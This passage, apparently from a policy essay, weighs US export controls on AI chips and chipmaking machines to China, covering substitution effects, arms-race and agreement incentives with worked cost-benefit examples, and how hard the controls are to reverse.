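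A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, even if the chip is slower. The supplier gets a guaranteed market, money for research and customers who will help fix its software. Without the controls, many of those customers would probably have stayed with Nvidia, whose software their engineers already know.

China has also put public money into its chip industry through a national fund, whose third round, launched in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But China was already trying to become self-sufficient, since the fund's first round dates from 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. The controls may have sped this up by giving private companies a reason to use Chinese chips, because subsidies don't make companies choose a worse chip when they can buy a better one.

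#### A harder race

Export restrictions could persuade Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep China permanently weak, and they might respond by spending more on AI, hiding more of the work, or releasing systems with less testing. Beijing called the chip bills a threat to supply chains, and Chow described the move to add them to the defence bill as a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

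Evidence of higher spending on chips is easy to find, but there is much less evidence that the controls lead Chinese developers to take more risks with safety, since they would have reasons to hurry even without the controls. The controls also haven't prevented the US and Chinese governments from talking. Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026 while Democrats in Congress pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

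#### A smaller chance of an agreement

Marsh, writing for the AI Futures Project, considers an agreed slowdown between the United States and China much safer than a race. The effect of controls on such a deal depends partly on which country is reluctant. If China is losing the race, it has good reason to want a deal, and controls strengthen that reason. But if the United States is confident of winning, it has less reason to offer one.

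In an example with invented values, an agreement with equal limits is worth 5 to each country, and a country signs only if it expects racing to be worth less. Each round of export controls makes racing worth 2 more to the United States and 2 less to China.

| | Racing is worth to the United States | Racing is worth to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2 | 6 | China refuses |
| One round of controls | 4 | 4 | Both sign |
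| Two rounds | 6 | 2 | The United States refuses |

An agreement becomes possible after the first round of controls, but the second round prevents it. An official could not tell whether tighter controls would help in 2026 without knowing which row of the table matches the actual situation, including how each government privately judges its chances.

The two countries could still reach a deal in the last row through better bargaining. An agreement is worth 10 in total and racing only 8, so China could offer concessions on trade or minerals until the United States was better off signing. No such bargain would exist if the controls raised the total from racing above 10 by making racing safer for the United States without making it equally worse for China. Marsh has a similar worry, that reducing the risks of a race could leave too little room for agreement.

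Export controls also make an agreement harder to verify, because they encourage smuggling and Chinese chip production, and inspectors would struggle to count chips from either source.

These arguments leave it uncertain whether export controls help or harm overall, and the AI Futures Project's staff disagree about them. Marsh thinks two points favour controls: the United States would probably use very powerful AI more wisely than China, and a longer lead would let American developers spend more on safety without falling behind.

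### Why machines look more promising than chips

Marsh rates controls on chip-making machines as "somewhat more promising" than controls on chips. A ban on chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, which a ban on machines makes harder to produce. If the United States sells neither, Chinese chip designers have eager customers but struggle to supply them. If it sells chips but not machines, they still struggle with supply and also have fewer customers.

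Marsh would therefore combine strict machine controls with looser chip controls, allowing exports of chips that can prove their location or carry other checks. Chinese companies could then get American compute legally, and much of it would already be countable if the two governments wanted an agreement. The United States would also keep some influence over the use of its chips. But the checks must survive a determined attack by a state, and nobody has shown that they can.

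Fist and colleagues want strict controls on both. They would answer that every legal sale reduces the American lead, whatever checks the chip carries. The disagreement is about the purpose of that lead. If the United States intends to win a race and use its lead to work on safety, it should not sell its rival the means to catch up. If it intends to make a deal, it may prefer a rival that depends on chips the United States can count.

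Controls on chipmaking machines can also backfire, because Chinese toolmakers gain a protected market when ASML cannot sell to China. Marsh accepts that this could outweigh the delay in the long run. The harm would come later than with chip controls, since a lithography scanner is much harder to copy than a chip design. If dangerous AI arrives within five years, a Chinese scanner industry that matures in 15 makes little difference.

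Export controls on chipmaking machines depend more on allies than controls on chips do, because Nvidia is American but the best lithography scanners are Dutch. If the United States forces the Netherlands to restrict exports, the Dutch might comply reluctantly and look for ways to do without American parts. A looser agreement among willing partners might last longer than a stricter one imposed by Washington.

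### Chinese chips and models since 2022

China has made progress despite the controls. In August 2023 Huawei surprised many people in Washington by releasing a phone with an advanced processor, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with deep-ultraviolet machines. But producing such chips in quantity is harder. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, which is fewer than one large American cluster can contain.

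Supporters of the controls cite the low output as a success, and critics cite the new factories as a failure. Both could be right, because the controls can reduce production now and increase it later. Chinese factories bought a record quantity of foreign machines in 2024, partly to stock up before further bans. Fist and colleagues point out that even the factories' limited output has relied on American and allied equipment. Present production is therefore weak evidence of how China would fare without imported machines.

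To measure the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know what China would have produced without them. That is difficult because several other things changed around the same time. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, China's subsidies were growing, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first broad controls, sharply increased demand for AI chips worldwide. Either the controls or a worldwide shortage might explain why Chinese companies bought so many domestic chips.

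Chinese models are even weaker evidence. DeepSeek did its cheap training run on Nvidia H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023. The run's success suggested to many people that the controls had failed, or had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, but it does not show what China can do without American chips. If the White House is right about Kimi K3, that model does not show this either.

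A lag of seven or eight months is also compatible with opposite conclusions. China might have caught up if it had been able to buy chips freely, or the lag might have been about the same because chips matter less than published research, talented engineers and distillation. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking whether Chinese companies delay projects or limit their customers because they lack compute. If the cloud route were actually closed, the controls could be tested more informatively, since the effect of scarcity on new Chinese models should then become visible within a year or two.

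### Export controls in the four futures

| Future | Controls on chips | Controls on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A loss of billions of dollars a year | A loss, much of it to Dutch and Japanese companies |
| Misuse and rivalry | A gain if compute gives China a dangerous advantage and retaliation stays limited | Probably a larger gain, at least until China makes its own machines |
| Hard alignment, scarce compute | Could be a large gain or a large loss | The same doubt, with better odds |
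| Hard alignment, compute no longer a constraint | A loss, with added hostility | A loss, with added hostility |

In the **mild future**, the co-benefits of either kind of control fall far short of its cost. American companies may get chips a little sooner, but mostly at the expense of other buyers. Controls are supposed to correct a market failure in which a chipmaker earns the profit on each sale while everyone shares the danger. This future has no such danger, so there is no failure to correct.

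In the **future where alignment is hard and compute is scarce**, export controls reduce the number of countries that can build a dangerous system. They do not restrict American companies, which are in the lead and so may well build one first. The controls reduce that risk only if they give American companies time that they use for safety, or if they bring China to an agreement.

The larger premium makes this harder than it was for a registry. At $5 billion a year, ten years of controls cost $50 billion. Suppose, as in the registry example, that an agreement prevents $1 trillion of damage, so each percentage point of extra probability is worth $10 billion. To break even, controls must make the agreement five percentage points more likely if this future is certain, or ten points more likely if its probability is one in two. If they instead make the agreement five points less likely, the total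 loss in this future is $100 billion. As the earlier break-even example showed, a measure with a high enough chance of backfiring is not worth buying at any price.

Export controls would have almost no benefit in a future where compute no longer constrains developers. China could build a dangerous system with the chips it already has, and the hostility that controls cause might make it harder for China and the United States to cooperate on the danger. A lead in chips could still let the United States run more AI systems for defence, but controls would not keep the technology from spreading.

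#### Is rivalry a sufficient reason?

In the **misuse-and-rivalry future**, compute matters for running models as well as training them. A single copy of a model needs few chips, but a state that wants thousands of copies searching for weaknesses in foreign power grids needs many. Export controls could limit the scale of such an operation even if China's models were as good as America's.

A longer lead also gives defenders more time to repair vulnerable software before attackers can find the same flaws. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, by the end of 2026. That left about four months to prepare.

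Export controls that cost $5 billion a year would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of a conflict costing $500 billion by one percentage point. But controls could also make an attack on Taiwan more likely, because China would lose less from a war that stopped TSMC's factories if it could no longer buy their best chips. If they raised the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point, that would cancel the benefit. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

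Someone who expects serious conflict with China and thinks that AI will affect the outcome could therefore support controls on grounds of rivalry, even without believing that alignment is hard. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, supports all three chip bills and bases much of her case on keeping American AI from the Chinese military, as Hendrix's transcript shows. But the rivalry argument still depends on a judgement about how likely conflict is and how China will respond, so it does not make export controls a no-regrets measure.

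### Reversing the controls

The American government can lift a chip control in a day, but restoring the previous market is much harder. It reversed its restriction on H20 sales within about three months and withdrew the diffusion rule before it had any effect. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, partly because they no longer trusted the supply. The AI OVERWATCH Act would add a legal obstacle by preventing a president from restarting sales of Blackwell chips during the first 18 months without a change in the law.

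The effects of export controls are harder to reverse once a rival industry has built its factories. A company deciding whether to build a $10 billion factory needs to expect enough sales to recover the $10 billion. Once the factory exists, the company will keep it running as long as each chip sells for more than it costs to make. Lifting the controls might lower prices and delay the next factory, but it would not close the factories the controls had helped create.

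Delaying controls also does harm, and the harm lasts longer for chipmaking machines than for chips. An AI chip that the United States sells to China will be outdated within several years, so a sale that the government regrets is a temporary mistake. An immersion scanner can produce chips for decades. Denying service would shorten its useful life, but Chinese engineers would learn to do some of the repairs.

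Someone who is unsure whether controls help therefore has a stronger reason to withhold machines than to withhold chips. A country that refuses to sell a scanner this year can still sell it next year, but a delivered scanner adds to China's capacity under every later policy. With chips, the ban may create the greater risk of lock-in, because it gives Chinese factories their customers.
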